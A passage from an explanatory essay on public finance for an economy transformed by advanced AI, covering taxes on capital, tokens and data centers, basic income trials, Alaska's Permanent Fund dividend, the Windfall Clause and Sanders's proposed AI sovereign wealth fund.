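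Taxing the normal return on capital goes against the usual advice. In a post-labor economy, the tax merely changes when people consume, but in an AGI-centered economy, people would get almost nothing without it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest building it on the corporate income tax, which already applies to non-human legal entities. The corporate tax would need to change, since its deductions for depreciation and interest nearly exempt the normal return.

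The model assumes that the AI entity pays its taxes, invests the same fraction of its resources whatever the tax rate, and has no other country to move to. The formula gives the amount of tax to charge, but collecting it might be harder, because a real government would be taxing the owner of all the means of production.

### Tokens, robots and computers

Most proposals to tax AI target something visible, whether robots, computing hardware or tokens (the small units of text or data that AI models process). Korinek and Lockwood judge these proposals by who uses the taxed item and for what. A family that asks an AI model to plan a holiday is consuming, while a builder who uses the same model to plan a bridge is producing. Taxing the builder's use raises the cost of the bridge and of the goods carried across it. Economists have accepted since the 1970s that governments should, as a rule, tax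 final purchases and not the inputs used to produce them.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Korinek and Lockwood's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI output | Use it in a post-labor economy, but only on consumers, through a VAT |
| Tax on robot or digital services | Services sold to people | Use it in a post-labor economy, when a person buys the service |
| Robot tax | Machines that firms own | Mainly for an AGI-centered economy, on robots owned by AI systems |
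| Compute tax | Computing hardware | Mainly for an AGI-centered economy; exempt AI development |

A VAT already makes this distinction, because businesses claim back the tax on what they buy. Politicians tend to prefer taxing business use rather than consumers. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that large AI companies process. His campaign told Bloomberg that the tax would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers.

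Taxing businesses' use of AI makes sense if the aim is to protect jobs. Bill Gates, who favors taxing tokens and robots, argues that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines." An American employer pays payroll tax on a bookkeeper's wages, but not on software that replaces the bookkeeper. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that a tax on machines that replace workers can steer inventors towards machines that help them instead. They add that this steering achieves little once human work has lost most of its value. Protecting jobs is therefore a reason to tax AI during the transition, but not to rely on such taxes afterwards.

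Gordon and Patel note that a tax that slows AI down will also raise less money, and that revenue from a tax on the computing used to train models would fall as training became more efficient. It is also hard to define what is being taxed. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asked in the Bloomberg article what counts as one robot, and how a tax office would identify one token when software can split and rearrange data endlessly.

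Some of the 2026 proposals in Congress avoid this by taxing data centers. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, describes a bill by Representative Andrea Salinas that would tax large data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour, which Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Electricity use is at least easy to measure. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner propose to stop data center owners from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, that deduction is sensible by itself because it leaves the normal return untaxed, but combined with the deduction for interest, it can turn the tax into a subsidy for equipment bought with borrowed money. Removing the subsidy for every industry would fit their theory better than removing it only for data centers. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, warn that singling out American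 data centers may move them abroad.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most detailed token tax in Congress is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced on August 6, 2026. According to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates, whichever is higher. These rates would increase as unemployment rises above 5 percent.

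Casar chose two measures to stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining what counts as a token, according to an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. At the starting rates, the token measure would affect only a company whose tokens were worth more than one and a half times its taxable revenue, perhaps because it gave many of them away or used them itself. For most sellers, the token tax would be a 3 percent tax on sales.

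All revenue from the AI tax would go to a new Work Protection Administration within the Department of Labor, which would pay states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to create jobs. *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, lists 17 fields for these jobs, including child care, housing and local news. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage and paid family leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could go to training.

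The tax is flawed by Korinek and Lockwood's standard because it falls on businesses that use AI as well as on consumers. So critics ask why Congress should not tax profits instead. Casar replied in the interview that a tax on AI use would grow as unemployment grew, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. By that reasoning, AI sales might be a good indicator of how much help workers need, but Congress could use them to set the size of a jobs program and still pay for it with a less harmful tax.

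A 3 percent tax on AI companies' sales would do little harm but also offer little protection for workers. A machine that does a bookkeeper's work for $4 an hour would cost $4.12 after the tax, compared with $30 for the bookkeeper. The tax would also raise little revenue. To match this year's payroll taxes, it would need to apply to $60 trillion in sales, far more than the US economy produces in a year. The sponsors want the tax to fund a jobs program rather than replace the payroll tax, and their rates would rise if mass unemployment arrived.

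The trigger is the weaker part of the design. The bill uses an official rate called U-4, which counts people looking for work and those who have stopped looking because they think there is none. A recession would raise U-4 even if AI caused none of the layoffs. AI could also cut pay, or push people into early retirement, without raising U-4 much. And if the program worked, the people it hired would no longer count as unemployed, so the tax rate would fall while the program still had to pay them.

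Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This rule would be awkward to enforce because, while a layoff leaves a record, it is much harder to show that a firm would have hired three graduates without the model. So far, American firms have mostly adjusted to AI by hiring fewer beginners.

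### Taxing capital and fortunes

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue for a steep, progressive tax on capital itself. They build on Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. As owners added hammers without more workers to use them, each hammer became less useful, so returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, in their view, this no longer happens and nothing restrains the concentration of wealth.

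The concentration would start from high inequality. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and it seems to be well above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Many poorer households hold most of their wealth in a house, which would be of little use to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could easily reach 0.95 without policies to prevent it. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

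Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would be the efficient choice in an economy without labor. But they disagree with Korinek and Lockwood about what a tax is for. Korinek and Lockwood's model measures how much each person consumes, which a consumption tax can equalize even if a handful of people own all the machines. Trammell and Patel also care about who owns the machines, because ownership brings power. Anyone who fears that a payment lasts only as long as its recipients can defend it has good reason to side with Trammell and Patel. They also suspect that the rich would put off spending until a friendlier government cut the consumption tax.

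One proposal would tax large inheritances most heavily and subsidize small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but died before using, so an inheritance tax discourages saving less than a tax on the living would.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers would end up paying the capital tax. If savers insist on a return of 4 percent after tax and the government takes 20 percent of the return, investments have to earn 5 percent before tax, and savers won't fund projects that would earn less. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. Albrecht adds that owners could escape the tax more easily if AI capital can multiply quickly and go anywhere, as Trammell and Patel expect. A worldwide agreement would stop them from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

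Capital taxes can push down wages, which is a good reason not to rush into heavy ones while most people live on wages. This reason weakens as wages shrink, because there is less pay for the tax to reduce. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel concede that this effect would be greater than today. When an economy grows by adding machines, a tax that reduces saving slows growth for as long as it lasts.

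Gordon and Patel favor more modest changes now, such as higher taxes on corporate profits and capital gains. They would also consider ending the American rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made during the previous owner's lifetime. They report that in Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario, taxing AI's gains at ordinary income rates would bring federal debt below its current share of GDP. Part of those gains would be rents, which Korinek and Lockwood also want to tax. The two camps agree more about policy for this decade than about policy for later ones.

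Capital's ability to move abroad limits all of these taxes. Owners rarely ship a factory abroad, but they can build the next one in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 percent a year and the investor puts all new money in the other country, the holdings there take around a decade to become twice as large as those in the country that raised its tax. If capital earns 100 percent, this takes a year. Today, a lack of skilled workers stops most tax havens from becoming industrial powers. Robots would remove that obstacle, and a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might soon be too strong for other countries to punish.

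### Countries without large AI companies

A country with no large AI companies has few AI profits to tax, but it can tax what its people buy. About 170 countries have a VAT. Low- and middle-income countries on average raise more than half of their tax revenue from goods and services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. In that respect, their tax systems are already closer to what Korinek and Lockwood recommend than rich countries' systems are. But total tax revenue is 13 percent of GDP in low-income countries and 19 percent in middle-income ones, compared with 31 percent in high-income countries.

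A VAT can cover an AI subscription from a foreign company, just as it can cover a film from a foreign streaming service. The law requires the seller to register, add the tax to the customer's bill and pay it to the government. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg that extending VAT to digital services it does not yet cover would be better than creating a tax on AI. VAT is fairly easy to enforce against a large company with many paying customers, but much harder against a small one or when people download a model and run it themselves.

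Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. A company that answers customers' questions from a data center on another continent usually has none. These treaties mostly don't restrict VAT. Britain, France and other countries have introduced digital services taxes on certain revenues of large technology companies, rather than on their profits. The United States considers these taxes discriminatory, and Canada dropped its own in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that tried to tax American AI companies could expect similar pressure.

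A VAT on foreign AI also helps a poor country less than it may seem to. If the seller adds the tax to the price, the country's own people pay it, and the foreign company's profits stay abroad. Under Korinek and Lockwood's equivalence, a consumption tax is a tax on residents' wages and initial wealth, so a country whose people own few machines would have little left to tax once their wages disappeared.

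Such a country might also stop catching up with richer ones. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers who could become much more productive with imported equipment and know-how. Trammell and Patel, citing a 2021 paper by Korinek and Stiglitz, say this process ends when machines can replace those workers. Each country's income would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital its people owned at the start. A poor country's government would have more reason than a rich one's to help its citizens acquire foreign assets early, while they still earned wages they could save.

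Natural resources could help some countries. American firms are building data centers in the Gulf for its energy, not its workers, and the host governments can charge for land and power. But foreigners own much of the developing world's resource wealth, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil field on earth, they would receive only around 5 percent of world income, the share that natural resources earn today. Most of the other money they need would have to come from transfers between countries, which Trammell and Patel consider even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

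## Providing income and ownership without wages

A government that has found something other than wages to tax still has to get the money to people. It could not simply use its existing programs, because most of them pay only people who have held a job.

### Benefits that depend on a job

An American needs about ten years of paid work to earn a Social Security pension. The amount depends on average pay over the best 35 years, and years without pay count as zero. Under the 2026 formula, a graduate who earns $60,000 a year for ten years and never finds another job would get about $1,200 a month, compared with about $2,350 for a colleague who earned the same salary for 35 years. The graduate would get about half the pension for less than a third of the contributions. But someone who stopped after nine years would have earned no pension and could apply only for means-tested help.

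A worker's Social Security pension also depends on what everyone else earns. The program adjusts the worker's past earnings for changes in the national average wage up to about age 60. This adjustment has nearly always raised pensions, because average wages have nearly always grown. If average wages fell by half, the adjustment would cut the pensions of people about to retire. People who had already retired would keep theirs, because pensions already being paid follow consumer prices instead.

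Unemployment insurance in most US states replaces around half of previous pay, up to a cap, for at most 26 weeks. Claimants must have earned enough in the past year or so, which means a graduate who has never had a job gets nothing. Congress can expand the program quickly. In March 2020 it extended help to the self-employed and added $600 a week to every claim. It let the last of the emergency programs lapse in September 2021, when employers were hiring again, but after AGI hiring might never recover.

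Employers also provide health insurance for roughly 155 million Americans under 65. Britain and Canada cover residents whether or not they work, so mass job losses there would threaten the health budget without taking away anyone's coverage. Most Germans belong to public insurance funds that take a percentage of their pay.

*20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's summary of a longer policy paper, proposes fixes to these programs. "Portable benefits" would follow workers from one job to the next, but someone else would have to pay in for workers who had no next employer. "Adaptive safety nets" would automatically expand cash support, training and wage insurance once disruption from AI passed a set threshold. People wouldn't have to wait for an emergency vote, but the threshold could misfire in the same way as the unemployment trigger in Casar's token tax.

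### Cash with no conditions

A universal basic income would avoid these tests by paying everyone. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of GDP. The net cost would be lower because people with high incomes would return much of the money in tax. Critics worry more that recipients would stop working and shrink the economy that funds the payments. Most of the research has tried to measure how much less recipients work.

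*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the largest American guaranteed-income trial of recent years. The trial was run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund. Researchers randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and paid a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. At the start, 58 percent of participants had a job and 32 percent had a disability, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research.

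In the revised version of the paper, recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year relative to the control group. They received $11,400 a year more than the controls, so they gave up roughly 18 cents of other income for each extra dollar. In the first version, the income loss was $1,500, and the share of people working or looking for work fell by 2.0 percentage points. Recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week, or about nine working days a year, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. Vivalt and colleagues call this a moderate effect and did not find that other productive activities made up for it. Recipients spent more across categories, but their well-being was higher only in the first year.

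Other trials had more favorable results on average. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?*, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each. In the 30 randomized trials with published results on jobs, the payments raised the share of people employed by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the 30 paid at least 500 people. Results from small trials vary more by chance, so the average deserves less weight than the OpenResearch finding.

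Trials abroad have found little reduction in work. In Germany, a three-year experiment gave just over a hundred people living alone €1,200 a month, and they went on working about 40 hours a week. In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages about $22 a month for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people there were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage labor into their own small businesses.

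Newer American pilots focus on people whose work is already insecure. Ann Arbor paid $528 a month for two years to 100 people on low incomes who worked for themselves (Shaw, *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*). In 2026 two nonprofits began the AI Dividend, which sends $1,000 a month for a year to workers who have lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI. They hope to reach 25 to 50 people, but their initial $300,000 is only enough for 25. BIEN (2026), an international network of basic income researchers and advocates, notes that the AI Dividend doesn't meet the network's definition of a basic income, which must be paid to everyone.

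### Forty years of dividends in Alaska

Alaska comes closest to paying everyone. Since 1982 the state has sent nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund, which it built from oil revenue. Children receive it too, so a family of four will get $4,800 in 2026.

In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2018), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied the effect of Alaska's dividend on employment. They compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states whose job markets had resembled Alaska's before 1982, when the payments began. Over the following three decades, the share of Alaskans with a job did not differ measurably from this comparison. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

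Jones and Marinescu suggest that two effects cancel out. People who receive money may want to work a little less, but when everyone in a state receives it at once, they spend it in local shops and restaurants, which then hire more workers. A trial that pays 1,000 people scattered over two states can detect only the first effect. The result does not settle the question, because the dividend is small and Alaska is unusual. But a study comparing Alaskan households, published the same year by Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn, found that larger dividends led people to work fewer hours.

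### Why no trial resembles an economy without jobs

In all these studies, people could combine the payment with wages, and those who cut back on work could return to it. A three-year payment also gives recipients good reason to keep their jobs, because they will need them when it ends. The money itself came from an economy that ran on other people's work. None of these conditions would hold in a post-labor economy, where the payment might be a household's whole income for life.

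Researchers count a fall in working hours as a loss because those hours produce something. If a machine could do the same work for less money, almost nothing would be lost, and a government would care more about whether people lived well without a job and whether landlords captured the cash payments by raising rents. Researchers can't learn much about rents from trials, because too few people in any one town receive the money to affect them.

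The gains in well-being in the OpenResearch trial may have faded partly because people knew the payments would end. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini followed Swedish lottery winners and found that large prizes raised life satisfaction for more than a decade, with no sign of fading. But the winners could still take a job whenever they wanted one, and they lived among neighbors who worked.

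### Whether payments should require work

Many governments require people on benefits to work or look for work. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Megan Juelfs ask how a planner who wanted the greatest total well-being would assign work and income as machines drove wages down. In simplified form, the planner wants person *i* to work only if

wᵢ × λ > dᵢ

where wᵢ is what the person's work produces, λ is the value of one more dollar of goods to the people who consume them, and dᵢ is how much the person dislikes working, after subtracting whatever he or she enjoys about it. Automation reduces both terms on the left. Machines lower the value of what the person produces, and an extra dollar matters less as everyone becomes richer. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If consumption per person quadruples while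 the value of a bookkeeper's work falls by three quarters, the case for making the bookkeeper work is one sixteenth as strong as before.

People with low productivity who dislike their jobs should therefore be the first to stop working. Work requirements have the opposite effect because they fall mainly on people with poor job prospects. Those who enjoy their work could continue, even for little or no pay.

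Korinek and Juelfs allow for exceptions where work benefits others by creating social ties or political stability, or where people underestimate how much they benefit from it themselves. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues tested the personal benefit with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them paid work and others the same amount of money without work. The work improved their mental well-being substantially more than cash alone did, and 66 percent of those employed were willing to continue for a time without pay. But people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, so the experiment may overstate how much a job would benefit an engineer who retired at thirty and has money and friends.

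If work gives people structure and company, governments have a reason to subsidize it, as Casar's jobs program would. Those benefits are a weaker reason to let people go hungry if they refuse a job. In the long run, Korinek and Juelfs would prefer society to find other sources of structure and company. Until wages fall, however, an unconditional payment large enough to live on would still reduce the amount of useful work people do. Korinek has suggested starting with a small basic income that grows automatically as labor's share of income declines.

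### Giving people assets

A basic income leaves the machines with their present owners. Universal basic capital would give everyone a stake in productive assets, so people would receive profits as owners and depend less on the state's goodwill. Nathan Gardels of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank that promotes the idea, notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the richest tenth of Americans own 93 percent of equities.

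The United States has begun giving people capital on a very small scale. Under a 2025 law, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. If the money earns 5 percent a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18, enough to pay out about $120 a year without drawing down the balance.

Britain tried something similar in 2005, when it began opening accounts with at least £250 for each child born since September 2002. A new government stopped the payments in 2011 to save money. Children kept what had already been paid, so a child born in 2010 still had an account while a sibling born in 2012 got nothing. Assets in people's own names survived the change of government better than the promise of further contributions.

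Private ownership can also fail. In 1992 Russia began giving each citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and factory managers and a few financiers ended up with much of the country's industry. A government can prevent this by forbidding sales, but if it holds the shares in trust, their owners depend on it again. It would also need to provide for children born after the shares are handed out, which is easier with a permanent public fund.

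### Pledges from AI companies

AI companies could also sign a commitment, in advance, to give away part of any profits that are enormous relative to the world economy, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Under their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

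World output is now about $120 trillion. A company that earned $2 trillion in a year, many times the profits of any company today, would owe about $171 billion under this schedule, or roughly $20 for each person on earth. The sum is modest, but unlike a national tax, it could reach people in countries with no AI industry.

The clause is attractive because each company thinks such profits unlikely, and the promise earns goodwill now. But a company would have the strongest motive to escape it just when it came due. OpenAI made a similar promise when it first took outside investment in 2019. It capped early investors' returns at 100 times their stake, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring that gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the shares and the right to more if the company's value rose far enough. The nonprofit received something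 valuable in exchange, but the parties had rewritten the promise long before any windfall arrived.

Altman proposed a compulsory alternative in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares to an "American Equity Fund", and private landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. Every adult would receive a yearly distribution of money and shares, which Altman estimated at $13,500 per adult after a decade, assuming that companies and land roughly doubled in value. After n years of the levy, the original owners would hold 0.975ⁿ of each company, which falls to one half after about 27 years.

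OpenAI's later proposal, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), has much less detail, and the company described it as "intentionally early and exploratory." Its Public Wealth Fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The hardest part is finding the money, and the proposal leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide together where it would come from. Gardels admires the plan's ambition but acknowledges that this question remains open. The paper also suggests shifting taxes toward capital and gains from AI, but does not commit OpenAI to a specific rate.

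Altman has since suggested that leading AI companies give a US fund 5 percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed 50 percent two weeks earlier.

### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, payable in enough newly issued shares to give the government half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. Existing owners would keep all their shares, but their percentage of the company would be halved. A company that underpaid would owe 60 percent instead of 50.

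The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, whether or not it made a profit. The bill's definition of AI business includes data centers, the chips and network equipment inside them, robots for commercial use, and the development or sale of any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Axios points out in *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) that this definition covers a very large number of companies.

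Many of these companies also have other businesses. The bill would therefore give them 90 days to separate their AI operations from the rest, after which the tax would fall only on the AI part. The two parts could not share directors or own stakes in each other. For a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine, just deciding what to separate might take more than 90 days.

"One-time" is slightly misleading, because whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number, including when it paid employees in stock. If it sold investors $100 of new shares, it would also give the fund $100 worth for free. This continuing charge would discourage new investment. Unlike a cash-flow tax, under which the state pays its share of the cost, it would give companies good reason to borrow instead of selling shares.

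Courts may strike down the bill. The Congressional Research Service, in *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), notes that companies or their shareholders may challenge its constitutionality, but does not discuss the grounds. One likely argument is that the transfer is a seizure of property rather than a tax, so the Fifth Amendment requires compensation. Another is that it is a "direct" tax, which Congress must divide among the states by population unless it falls on income. The bill calls the levy an excise on AI activity, and excises are exempt from that rule, but a court would also look at how the tax worked.

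### What $7 trillion would pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates the fund's value at current share prices. Paying out 5 percent a year would provide

$7 trillion × 0.05 = $350 billion

or about $1,000 for each of some 343 million people. Americans earn roughly $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so the payments would equal 2.7 percent of their pay.

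The fund needed to replace a fraction s of total wages W, at a payout rate r, is

F = sW / r

To replace half of wages at 5 percent, it would have to hold 0.5 × $13 trillion / 0.05 = $130 trillion.

| Size of fund | Yearly payout at 5 percent | Per person | Share of today's wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,000 | 2.7 percent |
| $130 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $19,000 | 50 percent |
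| $260 trillion | $13 trillion | $38,000 | 100 percent |

All the shares listed in the United States were worth around $70 trillion at the end of 2025, so even a tax that took the entire value of today's companies could not fill such a fund. Norway draws only about 3 percent a year from its oil fund so that the money lasts, and at that rate the United States would need $217 trillion. But a $130 trillion fund would come to about $380,000 per person, and Norway has already saved more than $300,000 for each of its citizens.

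The fund would also grow if AI companies did. At 20 percent a year after payouts, $7 trillion would become $130 trillion in about 16 years. No one should count on that, but a fund of AI shares would be worth most if AI took over most of the economy, which is when people would need it. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but most people would still have their wages.

That protection is incomplete. Wages could collapse while competition between AI companies kept their profits low, in which case the gains would go to customers, landowners and others outside the fund. Share prices also swing far more than household bills do. Futurism objected that OpenAI's plan would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. The objection is stronger against Sanders's fund, which would hold only AI companies, whereas OpenAI's could also own firms that use AI. Sanders's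 office notes that companies, not the government, would bear any losses, but people who had come to rely on the payments would bear them too.

Even the $350 billion is uncertain, because the bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. Large American companies typically pay annual dividends of little more than 1 percent of their market value. At 1.2 percent, the fund would collect $84 billion a year, or about $245 a person.

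### Who votes the shares

Sanders wants the voting power at least as much as the money. A seven-member commission would use the government's shares to put as many directors as possible on each company's board. The president would choose the commissioners from lists from congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and the Senate would confirm them. The fund would get half of every class of share, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would lose half their voting power.

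The commission's duties are to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It has no duty to seek high returns, and the directors it appointed could pursue its goals even at the expense of profits. That is consistent with Sanders's aim of letting the public stop harmful AI projects. But a commission that did its job well might therefore reduce the payments, and recipients might come to resent it. The legal scholars who first proposed this kind of equity tax, writing for the LPE Project, regard public control and revenue as complementary, but the two conflict when the safe choice is not the profitable one.

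The ban on using its votes to coordinate competing companies could undermine the commission's main purpose. If the commission thought all of them should delay a dangerous type of model, it could press each company separately, but a joint delay would look very much like coordination.

Critics at the American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, argue that federal directors would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. The government would also have a conflict of interest as a regulator. If it earned $350 billion a year from AI companies, it would lose money whenever it fined them, broke them up or let a cheaper foreign rival into the market. Feldstein and Vittori (2025), in *Trump's Sovereign Wealth Fund Brings High Stakes and Serious Risks*, warn of outright corruption. In Malaysia, officials and their associates stole billions of dollars from the state fund 1MDB.

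Norway reduces these dangers by investing its oil fund only abroad and holding small stakes in thousands of companies. A fund that exists to own American AI companies can do neither, but it could give up some control. When the US government took an $8.9 billion stake in the chipmaker Intel (IANS, *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies*, 2026), it asked for no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also has a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets it veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. A passive fund with a separate veto over dangerous projects would let the government intervene on safety without running the companies.

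The independence of Sanders's commission would depend on how secure its members' jobs were. The bill lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two federal agencies in 2020 and 2021. If the courts did the same here, a president could replace the commissioners at will and gain half the votes in nearly every important AI company. That would work against the bill's aim of keeping AI out of the hands of a few people.

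### What Alaska's legislature did

Alaska's constitution prevents a simple majority of legislators from spending the principal of the Permanent Fund, but it does not protect the dividend. For more than three decades this hardly mattered, because governors and legislators followed a formula in ordinary law that based each year's dividend on the fund's recent earnings. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, and oil revenue paid for most of the government. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for public services.

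Then the price of oil fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed part of the money for the dividend, cutting it from around $2,050 to $1,022 a person. A state senator sued, and Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula could not bind the legislature, which had to approve the money every year like any other spending. In 2018 legislators began drawing on the fund to run the government. They have set the dividend by political bargaining ever since, usually well below the old formula.

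Alaska's annual dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and an election was near, then fell to $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2026 dividend is $1,200 and the fund holds $91 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The fund amounts to over $120,000 for each Alaskan, and 5 percent of that share would be about $6,000. After inflation, the 2026 dividend is roughly a third of the first one, which was $1,000 in 1982.

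In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend and pay back what earlier cuts had taken. The legislature refused because paying for this would have required cutting schools and other services or introducing an income tax. Although voters had plenty of power over their legislators, they did not get the full payment, because many of them also wanted the services. Still, no legislature has dared to abolish the dividend in its 44 years.

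Sanders's bill would repeat a weakness in Alaska's design, because it authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund each year but does not require it to. The money could go to health care, education or housing as well as to direct payments. In a recession, those programs would compete with the payments for money, as Alaska's schools do now. Alaskans who want a firmer guarantee have proposed writing the dividend into the state constitution. The amendment would need the support of two thirds of each house before it went to the voters, and legislators would be voting to give up control of their largest source of revenue.

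## Markets and companies when labor is no longer scarce

Markets rely on most people earning money by working and then spending most of it. A baker opens before seven because commuters will pay for rolls, and the commuters can pay because employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues list more deliberate ways people put pressure on firms: boycotts, strikes, buying according to their values and avoiding jobs in certain industries. All of these depend on having money to spend or work to withhold.

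A dividend or a public fund would keep people buying goods, but it would not give them work to withhold. Their influence as customers would depend on how much they spent compared with everyone else.

### Who does the buying

Suppose a region has 100 building crews. Households spend $70 million a year on new homes and AI companies spend $30 million on data centers, so each crew costs $1 million and 70 crews build homes. Now suppose the AI companies raise their spending to $210 million, while households still spend $70 million. If there are still only 100 crews, each costs $2.8 million and only 25 build homes. Builders complete nearly two thirds fewer homes, even though nobody's income has fallen.

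If robots increased the number of crews to 280 at the old price, 70 crews would still build homes, and only households' share of the total would fall. Households are harmed when inputs cannot grow with demand, as with land and, at least for a while, energy. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich while losing influence over what the economy produces. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop maintaining the supply chains people need, since other customers pay more.

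Firms already sell a lot to other firms and still serve people. A steel mill may never deal with a consumer, but the carmaker that buys its steel has to sell cars to someone. An AI agent that buys groceries for a family also serves people. Korinek expects demand to shift from human consumption towards investment in AI. In a post-labor economy, that investment would still mostly serve human customers in the end, but in an AGI-centered economy a growing part of it would not.

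Giving people cash or assets would not require new market rules. But if land and electricity were scarce, extra payments would partly just raise their prices. Governments could then reserve some land and electricity for households, as they already do through zoning and rules about whose electricity is cut first in a shortage. Amending those rules would probably be enough as long as people still did most of the buying.

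### Laying off the customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might knowingly automate the jobs of their own customers. In its model, identical firms sell partly to the workers they employ. Suppose a worker costs $100 and a machine that does the same task costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70. Laid-off workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on this industry's products. Each layoff therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that laid off the worker loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

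Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop before they have replaced everyone. The share of tasks that each firm automates is

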